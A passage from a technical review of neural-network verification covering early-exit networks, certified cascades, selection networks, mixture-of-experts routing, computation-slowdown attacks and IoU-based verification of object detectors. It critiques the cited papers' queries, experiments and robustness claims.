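The condition on earlier exits only needs to cover the winner. If a runner-up passed the threshold at an earlier exit, the network returned the wrong class there, so x is still a counterexample. The winner and a runner-up cannot both pass at the same exit when T is at least 0.5, because softmax scores add up to 1.

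### One query per exit and runner-up

Algorithm 1 checks this definition directly. It goes through the exits in order, ending with the last layer. For each runner-up at each exit, it gives the verifier the part of the network up to that exit and the condition above. It returns UNSAFE as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample, and SAFE if the verifier finds none.

With C classes and E early exits, this takes (E + 1)(C − 1) queries. Elboher and colleagues count E(C − 1) + 1, which would be correct if the verifier handles all the comparisons at the last layer in one query. For a network with two early exits and 100 classes, the first formula gives 297 queries and the second gives 199.

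A counterexample exists exactly when one of these queries has a solution, so the algorithm is sound and complete if the underlying verifier is. The experiments use α,β-CROWN, which is guaranteed to be complete only for piecewise linear networks, according to MathWorks' documentation of its interface to the tool. The exits add softmax, so the verifier is not guaranteed to settle every query, even with unlimited time.

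The softmax threshold translates into a condition on the raw scores. Let m_r be the winner's lead over runner-up r before softmax. The winner's probability passes T exactly when

the sum of exp(−m_r) over all runner-ups is less than (1 − T)/T.

For two classes and T = 0.9, this reduces to a lead of more than ln 9, about 2.2, which is a linear condition. With ten classes, the sum has nine terms and the condition is no longer linear. A verifier without softmax could require all nine leads to exceed ln 81, about 4.4, which guarantees a score above 0.9. This stricter test rejects an input where the winner leads one class by 2.5 and the other eight by 6, even though the winner's score is 0.907. Elboher and colleagues report that their approach fails in tools that lack proper softmax support.

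The queries also combine conditions on several outputs, since a counterexample at exit 3 depends on the scores at exits 1 and 2. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, assumes a single network with one output, so a user would have to merge the exits into one output first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version whose queries can refer to several outputs and to hidden layers.

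### Two shortcuts

Algorithm 2 runs up to two tests at each early exit before it turns to the runner-ups.

The stop test checks whether the winner's score exceeds T for every input in the ε-ball. If it does, the algorithm returns SAFE. This is correct because every input that reaches this exit stops there with the right class, and the algorithm has already ruled out counterexamples at the earlier exits.

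If the stop test fails, the skip test checks whether the winner's score always exceeds 1 − T. If it does, the algorithm moves to the next exit without checking any runner-up at the current one. This is correct because the scores add up to 1, so the runners-up together score less than T and none can pass the threshold.

The skip test is easy to pass because, with T = 0.9, the winner's score only has to stay above 0.1. One successful test replaces the separate queries for all the runners-up.

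Consider a network with three classes, two early exits and T = 0.9. Over the whole ε-ball, the winner's score lies in [0.85, 0.97] at exit 1 and in [0.93, 0.99] at exit 2. Algorithm 1 checks two runner-ups at each exit and two at the last layer, which makes six queries, two of them about the entire network. Algorithm 2 needs three:

1. The stop test at exit 1 fails, because 0.85 is below 0.9.
2. The skip test at exit 1 succeeds, because 0.85 is above 0.1.
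3. The stop test at exit 2 succeeds, because 0.93 is above 0.9, and the algorithm returns SAFE.

It never analyses the layers after exit 2. An implementation could need only two calculations, since a lower bound of 0.85 on the winning class's score at exit 1 settles both tests there.

The stop test covers every input in the ball, including those that took an earlier exit. Suppose one input scores 0.97 at exit 1 but would score only 0.88 at exit 2. The network never computes the second score, but that score still makes the stop test fail. The algorithm then continues to the last layer, where the full condition excludes this input because the winner passed at exit 1. The stop test can therefore make the algorithm run longer than necessary, but it cannot cause a wrong answer.

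If neither test succeeds, the algorithm has made two extra queries at that exit and still has to check every runner-up. The extra queries are hard to justify for UNSAFE cases, where a verifier often finds a counterexample within seconds anyway.

The pseudocode covers only the outcomes SAFE and UNSAFE because the theorems assume a complete verifier. A real verifier can also return UNKNOWN. If the skip test returns UNKNOWN, the algorithm must check the runner-ups, but the pseudocode, read literally, would skip them. It could also return SAFE after a runner-up query returns UNKNOWN, which a correct implementation must not do. Elboher and colleagues report UNKNOWN results in their experiments, so their implementation evidently treats UNKNOWN as a separate outcome.

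The queries at successive exits share an ε-ball and the network's first layers, so a verifier could in principle reuse some of its work. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examines a related technique, which stores sets computed at intermediate layers and reuses them in later queries. How often a stored set could be reused varied widely between scenarios.

### Trace stability

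The trace of an input is the sequence of layers it passes through before it leaves the network. Elboher and colleagues call the trace of x₀ stable if every input in the ε-ball has the same trace, so that they all leave at the same exit. When the trace is stable, Algorithm 2 does not have to analyse any layers after that exit. If all the inputs leave with the right class, the stop test succeeds there, and if some leave with the wrong class, the runner-up queries at that exit find a counterexample.

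This gives a better worst-case bound. Suppose that no layer has more than k neurons. A ReLU network with d layers then has up to 2^(kd) combinations of active and inactive neurons. If the trace is stable and contains t layers, the running time of Algorithm 2 is at most

2^(kt) times a polynomial in the number of neurons.

For a network with six layers of 50 neurons, the number of combinations falls from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰ if every input exits after the first layer. The running time is still exponential, but in the depth at which inputs exit rather than the depth of the whole network. Complexity theorists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable.

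The proof of this bound has a gap. It uses linear programming to solve each combination of active and inactive neurons, which handles the ReLUs but not a softmax threshold. At one point, Elboher and colleagues write that they set the threshold on the raw scores, which would keep each case linear. But the skip test relies on scores that add up to 1, and raw scores do not. The complexity bound and the skip test therefore apply to different versions of the exit rule.

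The algorithm gives correct answers even without stability, so nobody has to establish it in advance. In the three-class example, the trace is unstable because some inputs leave at exit 1 and others at exit 2, but Algorithm 2 still finished before the last layer.

### Experiments on four networks

Elboher and colleagues first trained each network without exits. They then froze it and trained the exits one at a time, so its last layer still computes the same function as before. Each exit is one fully connected layer followed by a softmax. The team tested on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats.

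| Network and data | Parameters | Position of the early exits | Test images that leave at the first exit | Accuracy without and with exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-6, MNIST | 1.5 million | After layers 1, 2 and 3 | 97.7% | 98.18%, 98.20% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 million | After convolutional layers 1 and 2 | 59.2% | 70.02%, 69.93% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | After blocks 1 and 2 | 66.6% | 86.43%, 86.11% |
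| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 million | After convolutional layers 6 and 10 | 82.7% | 93.45%, 93.14% |

The exits hardly affect accuracy. For verification, Elboher and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on an Apple M3 computer, using 100 images per network and five values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1, with a limit of 30 minutes per example. The next table compares the two algorithms on the same early-exit networks, with mean times in seconds.

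| Network | SAFE, Algorithm 1 | SAFE, Algorithm 2 | UNSAFE, Algorithm 1 | UNSAFE, Algorithm 2 | UNKNOWN results, Algorithms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-6 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 672, 652 |
| LeNet-5 | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 253, 256 |
| ResNet-18 | 409.4 | 42.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 159, 162 |
| VGG-16 | None proved | 1,532 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 68, 53 |

The shortcuts make SAFE cases about 8 to 11 times faster on the three smaller networks. On ResNet-18, the median time falls from 376 to 19 seconds, a larger drop than in the mean, so Algorithm 2 finishes most SAFE cases quickly and a few slow ones raise its average. UNSAFE cases take slightly longer on every network, as expected given the extra tests.

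On VGG-16, Algorithm 1 proved nothing within the time limit of 1,800 seconds. Algorithm 2 found proofs, but they took 1,532 seconds on average, so a network of this size is near the limit of what the method could handle on that machine.

The UNKNOWN counts for MNIST do not fit the stated design. One hundred images at five values of ε make 500 cases, but FC-6 has 672 UNKNOWN results under Algorithm 1 and 652 under Algorithm 2, not including SAFE or UNSAFE results. Elboher and colleagues mention adding intermediate values of ε, so they may have used more than five. They may also have counted the verifier's individual queries rather than whole cases. Without the true total, the share of MNIST cases that were UNKNOWN is unclear.

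Timeouts alone probably don't explain the 672 UNKNOWN results either. At 30 minutes each, that many timeouts would take two weeks, and the average proof on this network takes about a second. Elboher and colleagues say the other main cause of UNKNOWN results is failed assertions inside the verifier, often due to loose bounds.

They also recorded where each proof finished. On ResNet-18, 39 of the images with SAFE results normally leave at the first exit, and the proofs for 37 of these finished there too. This suggests that the traces were usually stable, or close enough for the stop test to succeed. On LeNet-5, the verifier found every counterexample at the first exit, regardless of which exit the original image took, so this was also where the network could most easily be led into a confident mistake.

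### Networks with and without exits

Elboher and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on the original networks, without exits, to test whether exits help, because both algorithms in the previous comparison ran on networks with exits. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding exits cut the total time for SAFE queries from 1.55 to 0.37 hours but raised the total for UNSAFE queries from 136 to 208 seconds. The pattern does not depend on the Apple hardware, since on an Nvidia A100 GPU, SAFE time fell from 1.31 to 0.28 hours and UNSAFE time rose from 94 to 148 seconds.

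The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Elboher and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on 25 images at each of three values of ε. At 0.1, every case was UNSAFE with and without exits. At 0.01, the verifier found counterexamples for 20 images with exits and 21 without, and did not resolve the others. At 0.001, with exits, it proved 14 images SAFE in about an hour and left the other 11 UNKNOWN. Without exits, it proved none SAFE before a two-hour timeout.

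The radius in that last test is about a quarter of one brightness level, so a ball of that radius around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. The 14 proofs are valid for the mathematical function, and they show that the verifier can handle a network it otherwise could not. However, they provide little evidence about robustness to changes that could occur in a stored photograph.

### Thresholds and exit positions

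A higher threshold T sends more inputs to deeper layers. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network with ε = 0.005, Elboher and colleagues found that raising T increased accuracy and robustness, but also the time needed to run and verify the network. At T = 1, no input can exit early, so the network behaves like the original. Robustness was highest and verification took longest at this setting.

The score behind this result is the number of SAFE cases divided by the total number of SAFE and UNSAFE cases. It leaves out UNKNOWN cases, so a network can score well because the verifier settled only a few easy queries. Research on certified robustness usually uses a stricter measure. In *MACER* (2020), for instance, a test sample counts as correct only if its certified radius reaches ε, so an undecided sample counts as a failure.

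The choice of score matters for the experiment on exit positions. Elboher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-18, one with a single exit after the first block and the other with a single exit after the second. The version with the earlier exit was slightly less accurate (87.6% against 89.2%) but faster (31 milliseconds per image against 37). They conclude that it was also more robust.

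| Exit position | SAFE | UNSAFE | UNKNOWN | Score without UNKNOWN | SAFE share of all cases | Possible range of the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 121 | 109 | 190 | 52.6% | 28.8% | 28.8% to 74.0% |
| After block 2 | 85 | 108 | 227 | 44.0% | 20.2% | 20.2% to 74.3% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published counts. The range runs from the case where no UNKNOWN input is robust to the case where all of them are. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the counts do not establish which network is more robust. The numbers of counterexamples are also nearly the same, at 109 and 108. The earlier exit allowed 36 more proofs, which is evidence that it made the network easier to verify.

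### Do exits make a network easier to verify?

The evidence is fairly good for a network that will run with exits anyway. The proofs apply to the network that people would actually use, and on ResNet-18 they took about a quarter of the time. This speedup was not obvious beforehand, because Elboher and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds many queries in the worst case, and that each includes a softmax threshold that ordinary robustness queries don't have.

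The case is weaker for someone who wants to verify an existing network without exits. A proof that finishes at the first exit covers the first few layers and the small classifier attached to them, but not the original last layer, which may return a different class for some inputs in the ball. The owner of the original network gets a guarantee only by deploying the augmented network in its place. On CIFAR-10, this lowers accuracy by up to about a third of a percentage point, and the threshold experiment suggests that it also reduces robustness somewhat.

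A plausible explanation for the loss of robustness is that an exit can return a wrong class that later layers would have corrected. An exit can also protect an input by returning the right class before later layers change it, but the counterexamples on LeNet-5 all appeared at the first exit, which suggests that this protective effect was weaker there. The size of the loss is uncertain because the comparison between T = 1 and lower thresholds uses the score that excludes UNKNOWN cases.

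It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the exits and how much from verifying a shallower network. If most proofs finish at the first exit, the verifier mainly works on a network of a few layers, which would be easy to verify on its own. A comparison with a separate shallow network of similar accuracy would help separate the two effects. Unlike the shallow network, an early-exit network has the advantage that it can still use deeper layers for difficult inputs.

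Other methods also change a network to make proofs easier. *VNN* (2023) describes "verification-friendly" networks, including ones that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, for which a verifier could prove robustness on up to 76 times more samples. Elboher and colleagues regard exits as a separate technique that could be combined with certified training, the group of methods that includes the IBP training of Gowal and colleagues.

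They nevertheless compare their five-layer network with exits to a seven-layer network with certified training. They cite 78.82% accuracy and 64.41% robustness for the seven-layer network at ε = 2/255 (about 0.0078). Their own network reaches 71.34% accuracy and 60.61% robustness at ε = 0.005 and T = 0.9. They take this as evidence that their smaller network preserves robustness.

The comparison does not support that conclusion. The early-exit network was tested at a radius about 36% smaller, and a network that is robust within one radius is also robust within any smaller one. The robustness figures probably also use different measures, since Elboher and colleagues exclude UNKNOWN cases from theirs. The sample may also be small. If the score comes from at most 100 images, 60.61% can only be 20 out of 33, 40 out of 66 or 60 out of 99. Even with 99 decided cases, chance could easily shift the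 result by several percentage points. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, reports averages and standard deviations over three random seeds. A fair comparison would use the same ε and images for both networks and count UNKNOWN as a failure.

### Other properties and exit rules

The robustness property constrains only the predicted class, not the exit at which an input leaves. An attacker who forces inputs to late exits, wasting computing time, does not violate the property if the class stays the same.

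Elboher and colleagues suggest extending the method to other requirements, such as limits on a control signal. Their general formula replaces the runner-up condition at exit k with an arbitrary condition on the output, but still requires only that the winner has not passed the threshold at an earlier exit. This is enough for robustness, because an early exit with any other class is already a counterexample. For other properties, the formula can report a counterexample that never occurs. An input may leave at exit 1 with a different class and an acceptable output, while exit 2 would have produced an unacceptable one. The general formula has to require that no class has passed the threshold at an earlier exit.

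A typical fairness property compares two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and requires similar outputs for both. The proposed formula compares the outputs at the same exit, but the two inputs may leave at different exits. A complete check has to cover every pair of exits, so three possible exits would give nine combinations.

Some networks use entropy instead of the highest score to decide when to stop. The entropy H is the sum of −p ln p over all class scores p. It is zero when one class has a score of 1 and largest when all scores are equal. The highest score is at least e^(−H), so an entropy below 0.1 guarantees a highest score above 0.90. A stop test for this rule would have to show that the entropy is always below the threshold and that the winner always has the highest score.

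*Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, there is an entropy threshold at which every sample in a given data set that exits early gets its correct class. All the samples also exit by a certain depth, which does not increase if the designer adds more layers. The guarantee of correctness differs from local robustness, which can hold even when the predicted class is wrong. However, the theorem covers only the samples themselves, not slightly altered versions of them.

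Statistical methods can set the threshold so that early exits rarely cause harm. *Fast yet Safe* adapts one family of these methods, risk control, to tune a trained network so that inputs exit early only when the output is good enough. The guarantee is statistical and does not cover every input in a ball, but it requires no analysis of the layers, so it suits networks too large to verify.

Confidence scores may be a poor guide to when a network should stop. Many designers try to calibrate them, so that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* argues that calibration alone is not enough, and proposes a criterion based on both whether the prediction is correct and how much more computation continuing would take. If designers adopt such exit rules, the stop and skip tests will need new conditions, because both depend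 on a fixed threshold for the softmax score.

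## Cascades and networks that choose between models

An early-exit network determines how many of its own layers to run. Other systems choose between separate models. In a cascade, one model answers if it can and otherwise passes the input to the next. Some designs use a small selection network to assign each input to a model, and mixture-of-experts language models choose between small networks inside their layers. In all of these systems, a slight change to the input can alter which model or small network is used, so a proof about one of them may not hold for the whole system.

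### Cascades with false certificates

A cascade combines several classifiers, each with a sound verifier. For a given input, it tries the classifiers in a fixed order and returns the class from the first one that its verifier certifies as locally robust at that input, using that classifier's certificate as its own. If the verifiers certify none of them, the cascade returns the last classifier's class without a certificate. Designers hope that classifiers robust on different inputs will together cover more inputs than any one of them.

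*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade's certificates can be false even when every stage's certificates are true. A stage's certificate guarantees that this stage predicts the same class throughout the ε-ball, but for some inputs in the ball the cascade may use a different stage, which may predict a different class.

A cascade with two stages and a single number x as input shows the problem. Let ε = 1.

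- Stage 1 predicts class A below 2 and class B from 2 upwards.
- Stage 2 predicts class A below 0 and class B from 0 upwards.

At x = 0.8, the ball runs from −0.2 to 1.8. Stage 1 predicts A throughout the ball, so the cascade returns A with a certificate. At x′ = 1.5, the ball runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and contains the point where stage 1's prediction changes, so stage 1 gets no certificate and the cascade moves on to stage 2. Stage 2 predicts B throughout the ball, so the cascade returns B, also with a certificate, although the two inputs are only 0.7 apart.

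Both stages' certificates are true. Stage 1 predicts A at 1.5 and stage 2 predicts B at 0.8, but the cascade uses neither prediction. The cascade certifies every input, even though its answer changes from A to B at x = 1. Its certificates are false from 0 up to 2, the range where the two stages disagree.

Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack. The attack picks a stage that predicts a different class at x, then searches the ball for an input that this stage certifies and all earlier stages fail to certify. They tested it on cascades of two to seven networks that another team published in 2018. The table shows four of their 15 results. "Certified" is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies.

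| Data and ε | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed as certified | Share of those claims with a counterexample | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% |

On MNIST, the cascades were far less robust than a single network. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always" below the certified accuracy of its best member, but in their figures this is true in only seven of the 15 cases. In the other eight, including all those on CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy was higher. A stronger attack might find more counterexamples, so it is still unclear whether the cascades in those eight cases are more robust than their best members.

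### What a proof about a cascade has to cover

One way to prove a cascade robust is to show that it uses the same stage for every input in the ball and that this stage always predicts the same class. Another is to find every stage it might use for some input in the ball and show that they all predict the same class.

Both work in the example. At x = −0.5, the ball ends at 0.5, and every input in it is more than 1 away from the point where stage 1 changes its answer. Stage 1 therefore gets a certificate throughout the ball, and the cascade always returns A. At x = 3.5, stage 1 gets a certificate at some inputs in the ball but not at those below 3. The cascade still always returns B, because both stages predict B throughout the ball.

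When a cascade uses a verifier to choose a stage, it is hard to prove that the choice stays the same for nearby inputs. If a stage is robust at x within 2ε, it is also robust within ε at every input x′ in the ε-ball around x. But the cascade uses the stage only if the verifier proves this robustness, and the verifier may succeed at x and time out at x′. Proving that the choice stays the same would therefore require reasoning about the verifier's behaviour, including its time limit. Early-exit networks avoid this difficulty because they stop when a score passes a threshold, and Elboher and colleagues include this condition in the query.

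Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting as a sound alternative, in which every network votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. The system certifies the result only if the certified votes for the winner outnumber the certified votes for any other class plus all uncertified votes. Only the uncertified networks can change their votes within the ball, so the winner would stay ahead even if they all switched to the same rival. With three equally weighted networks, two certified votes for the same class are enough.

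In their thought experiment, three networks that are each certified on 50 of 100 images are certified on 75 when they vote, because two of the three are certified on each of those 75. They found such gains hard to achieve on realistic data. Voting also loses the time that a cascade saves, since every network and its verifier must run on every input.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) bounds a cascade's robust risk, the probability that a random input has a perturbed version that the cascade gets wrong. Each stage of the cascade can abstain on some perturbed versions of an input, but it gives the same label to all the versions it answers. The bound limits the cascade's average failure rate but does not certify any particular input.

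### Certifying the selection as well

A selection network makes the choice explicit. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined a large, accurate core network with a smaller one trained to be easy to certify. For each input, a selector s returns 1 for the certification network or 0 for the core network:

F(x) = s(x) · F_certify(x) + (1 − s(x)) · F_core(x).

To certify an input, the system must prove that s is 1 throughout the ball and that the certification network keeps its class there. If the selector could return 0 anywhere in the ball, the core network might classify the input instead, so the system gives no certificate unless the core network provably predicts the same class. According to eth-sri's *ACE*, the published code for this design, certifying the core network is usually neither feasible nor successful.

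The selector can be a separate network or a rule that chooses the certification network when the entropy of that network's output is low. If the selector is a separate network, a verifier bounds its score over the ball. If a positive score selects the certification network, a range of 0.3 to 1.1 proves that the choice is the same throughout the ball, but a range of −0.1 to 0.8 does not.

In 2021, Müller and colleagues reported 90.1% accuracy on unperturbed images and 27.5% certified robustness on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. At the same radius, the seven-layer network with certified training from the previous section was less accurate but had more than twice the certified robustness. The selector therefore lets a designer gain accuracy by giving up guarantees on many images. An image sent to the core network may still be robust, but nobody has proved that it is.

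Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended the design to networks too large for exact verifiers by using randomised smoothing. This technique adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If that class gets at least a share p of the votes and no other class gets more than q, the result cannot change within a distance

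R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee is probabilistic because p and q come from samples.

Horváth and colleagues smooth both the selector and the certification network and use the smaller of the two radii. With σ = 0.5, if the certification network assigns 99% of the noisy copies of an input to one class and 1% to another, its radius is 1.16. If the selector chooses that network on only 90% of the noisy copies, the selector's radius, and therefore the system's, is 0.64. When the samples are not enough to determine which network the selector chooses, the system either returns a class that both networks agree on or abstains.

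On ImageNet, the core network alone reached 83.4% accuracy without any certificates. The certification network alone reached 57.2%, with 42.2% of images certified at radius 1.0. A low entropy threshold for the selector gave 80.0% accuracy with 28.2% of images certified, which kept most of the core network's accuracy and about two thirds of the certification network's certificates.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

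A mixture-of-experts model makes such choices many times for each input. Some of its layers contain small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of one), a router scores the experts in a layer, and the layer runs only the K with the highest scores. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, has 24 layers with 60 experts each and runs four per layer for each token, which uses 2.7 billion of its 14.3 billion parameters.

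In principle, a verifier could treat routing much as it treats undecided ReLUs. Suppose a layer runs two of four experts and the router's scores over the ball lie in these ranges:

- expert 1: 2.0 to 2.4
- expert 2: 1.1 to 1.6
- expert 3: 1.3 to 1.5
- expert 4: −0.5 to 0.2

Expert 1 always runs and expert 4 never does, so the verifier must check two cases, one with expert 2 and one with expert 3. The number of cases grows rapidly when the ranges are wide. Choosing four experts out of 60 allows 487,635 combinations for a single token in a single layer. The output can also jump when one expert replaces another, whereas a ReLU's output changes continuously.

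Little work has been published on verifying this kind of routing, and it offers only statistical guarantees. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first routing-aware certification framework for mixture-of-experts language models. They found that altering the input changed the chosen experts for more than half of the tokens in two models. When they required the experts to stay exactly the same, their method certified nothing. They therefore choose a larger pool of experts, certify that routing stays within it, and then certify the predicted class of a network restricted to that pool. Both certification steps use randomised smoothing, applied by masking random words.

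On 100 sentences labelled as positive or negative, an existing smoothing method certified 94 for Qwen1.5-MoE, and attacks broke 31 of those certificates. With the routing check, the method certified 64 and attacks broke 4. For Phi-3.5-MoE, the check reduced the number of certificates from 94 to 38 and the number that attacks broke from 34 to none. Some of this improvement may come from smaller certified radii, since the attacks could change only as many words as the certificate allowed.

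Wang and colleagues attribute the broken certificates to routing, because a different choice of experts amounts to a different function. This explanation is doubtful because the theorem behind randomised smoothing holds for any fixed function from inputs to outputs, whatever happens inside the model.

Another explanation lies in the formula behind the certificates, which requires the winner's lead in the vote to exceed 2γΔ, where Δ is the chance that a changed word escapes masking and γ is the probability of a given prediction when it does. The experiments mask 20% of the words, so Δ is about 0.8 for one changed word. With the safe value γ = 1, the lead would have to exceed 1.6, but it cannot be more than 1. Every certificate therefore relies on a lower γ, which Wang and colleagues estimate from samples.

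Their results for different pool sizes also suggest that the guarantee is unreliable. With a pool of 40% of the experts, attacks broke 45% of the certificates, although the stated confidence was 90%. That was more than without any routing check. The pool also contains only the experts chosen most often across the sentence, so a single token can use an expert outside it. The restricted network then computes something different from the original.

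### Running time as a property

When a system adapts its computation to the input, an attacker can also target the amount of computation it uses. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Panda?* that small perturbations can keep a multi-exit network from becoming confident, so that almost every input runs through all the layers. Ordinary attacks that aim for a wrong class rarely had this effect, and often made the networks stop sooner with a confident but wrong prediction.

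The delay matters most when the first part of a network runs on a small device and the rest on a remote server. In one arrangement, the device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server, but under attack it sent 96%, and the average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On a harder data set, where the device normally sent 67% of images, the delay rose from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds.

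Hong and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data. They scored each network's use of its exits from 0 (no early exits) to 1 (almost immediate exits). Adversarial training raised the score under attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, compared with 0.77 for the undefended network on ordinary images. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to about 72%.

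A verifier can rule out such slowdowns within a given ball. If the stop test of Elboher and colleagues succeeds at exit k, every input in the ball stops there or earlier. If layer i takes cᵢ operations and the exits up to k take e operations in total, no input in the ball can cost more than

c₁ + … + c_m + e,

where m is the last layer before exit k. If exit k comes halfway through the computation, for example, no perturbation in the ball can force the network to run the other half. For a network split between a device and a server, a proof at the device's last exit guarantees that no input in the ball needs the server.

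Many existing robustness proofs also limit running time. On ResNet-18, most of the proofs for images that normally leave at the first exit finished there, so the perturbations covered by those proofs cannot push the network past that exit. A proof that finishes only at the last layer guarantees the class but does not limit running time.

Limiting computation alone requires a weaker condition than the stop test, because some class has to pass the threshold but it need not be the winner. The exact query is whether the ball contains an input for which every class stays at or below the threshold at all exits up to k. If there is no such input, every input in the ball stops by exit k, although some may stop with the wrong class. A system with a strict deadline could use this query even for inputs where robustness fails.

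The depth limit in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* holds wherever the designer places the exits, but an attacker could still slow the network down with slightly altered samples. Running time also depends on the hardware, other programs running on it and, for a split network, the connection to the server, so a limit on operations doesn't guarantee a limit in milliseconds.

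## Object detection: the properties and a runway detector

An object detector locates the objects in an image. For each candidate object, it returns a bounding box with four coordinates, an objectness score (an estimate of the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each class. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence of a box as its objectness score times its class probability. A detector can produce thousands of overlapping boxes for one image, and later steps remove duplicates and boxes with low scores.

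A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but a detector's bounding box almost always moves slightly when the image changes. A robustness property for detectors therefore has to specify how much movement is acceptable.

### Intersection over union

The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Write a box as [x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂], where (x₁, y₁) is its lower-left corner and (x₂, y₂) its upper-right corner. If the predicted box has area P, the true box has area T, and they share an area I, then

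IoU = I / (P + T − I).

The formula subtracts I because P + T counts the shared area twice. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10] and the detector predicts [1, 1, 11, 11], the boxes share an area of 9 · 9 = 81, so the IoU is 81/(100 + 100 − 81) = 81/119, or about 0.68. Researchers commonly accept a predicted box if its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold τ of 0.5.

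Most verifiers cannot check this condition directly, because no finite set of linear inequalities can express it. For example, if the predicted box lies inside the true one, then I = P and the IoU is P/T. With T = 100, an IoU of at least 0.5 means that the predicted box's width times height is at least 50. In a plot of width against height, the boxes with an IoU of exactly 0.5 (such as 5 by 10, about 7.07 by 7.07, and 10 by 5) lie on a curve.

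### Missed objects, wrong classes and false detections

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, define three failures that a proof should exclude:

- Missed object: for some true object, no predicted box has an IoU above τ.
- Wrong class: for some true object, no predicted box has both an IoU above τ and the right class.
- False detection: for some predicted box, no true object of the same class has an IoU above τ with it.

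A misplaced box counts as a missed object once its IoU falls below τ. The definitions also compare the number of predicted boxes with the number of true objects, because a single box could otherwise count for two objects close together.

The experiments cover only images with one object and networks that always return exactly one box. A misplaced box is then both a missed object and a false detection, so one query covers both failures. The proofs do not address images without a runway, for which such a network would still return a box.

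To check the IoU condition with an existing verifier, Elboher and colleagues first remove the division. If U is the area of the union, then IoU > τ exactly when

I − τU > 0.

They add layers to the end of the network that compute I, U and this difference, and use α,β-CROWN to check whether the difference is always positive. The new condition, which they describe as linear, is linear in I and U but not in the network's output, because each area contains a width multiplied by a height and both lengths depend on that output. The verifier therefore still needs bounds on products, such as McCormick's inequalities, and α,β-CROWN is no longer guaranteed to be complete, as with softmax exits.

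The class needs a second query, an ordinary local robustness query. The detector is SAFE if both queries are SAFE, and UNSAFE if either is UNSAFE. Since one query may be much harder than the other, the algorithm gives each a short time limit and doubles it until the results show whether the detector is SAFE or UNSAFE. A faster version first searches for counterexamples to both queries, then tries quick bounds on both, then starts the full search.

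The team trained three detectors, each with a few convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected ones. The LARD dataset contains aerial images of runways taken during landing approaches, MNIST-OD places a handwritten digit at a random position on a black background, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

| Data | Image size | Classes | Parameters | Class accuracy | Mean IoU |
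|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD | 224 × 224 | 1 | 16.9 million | Not applicable | 0.52 |
| MNIST-OD | 90 × 90 | 10 | 2.0 million | 98.4% | 0.864 |
| GTSRB | 64 × 64 | 43 | 2.0 million | 83.2% | 0.732 |

The tests covered 100 images from each data set at 17 values of ε. The verifier proved more images SAFE as ε became smaller. On the traffic signs at ε = 0.01, raising the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.7 increased the number of counterexamples from 4 to 28 and then to 58. At ε = 0.0001, the same increases reduced the number of proofs from 100 to 84 and then to 55.

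These counterexamples may reflect inaccurate boxes rather than sensitivity to noise. The traffic-sign detector's average IoU is 0.732, so at τ = 0.7 many of its boxes probably fail before the image is perturbed, or are so close to the threshold that almost any change makes them fail. The runway detector has the same problem even at τ = 0.5, because its average IoU is only 0.52. Reporting how many unperturbed images already fail would separate detections that were inaccurate from the start from those that fail only under perturbation.

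### A runway detector in two steps

In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, studied a detector that finds the runway for a camera-based landing system. Their property requires the IoU between the predicted and true boxes to stay at or above 0.5 for every allowed change to the image. They assume that these changes do not move the runway in the image, which is reasonable for changes in noise and lighting but not for a rotation of the camera.

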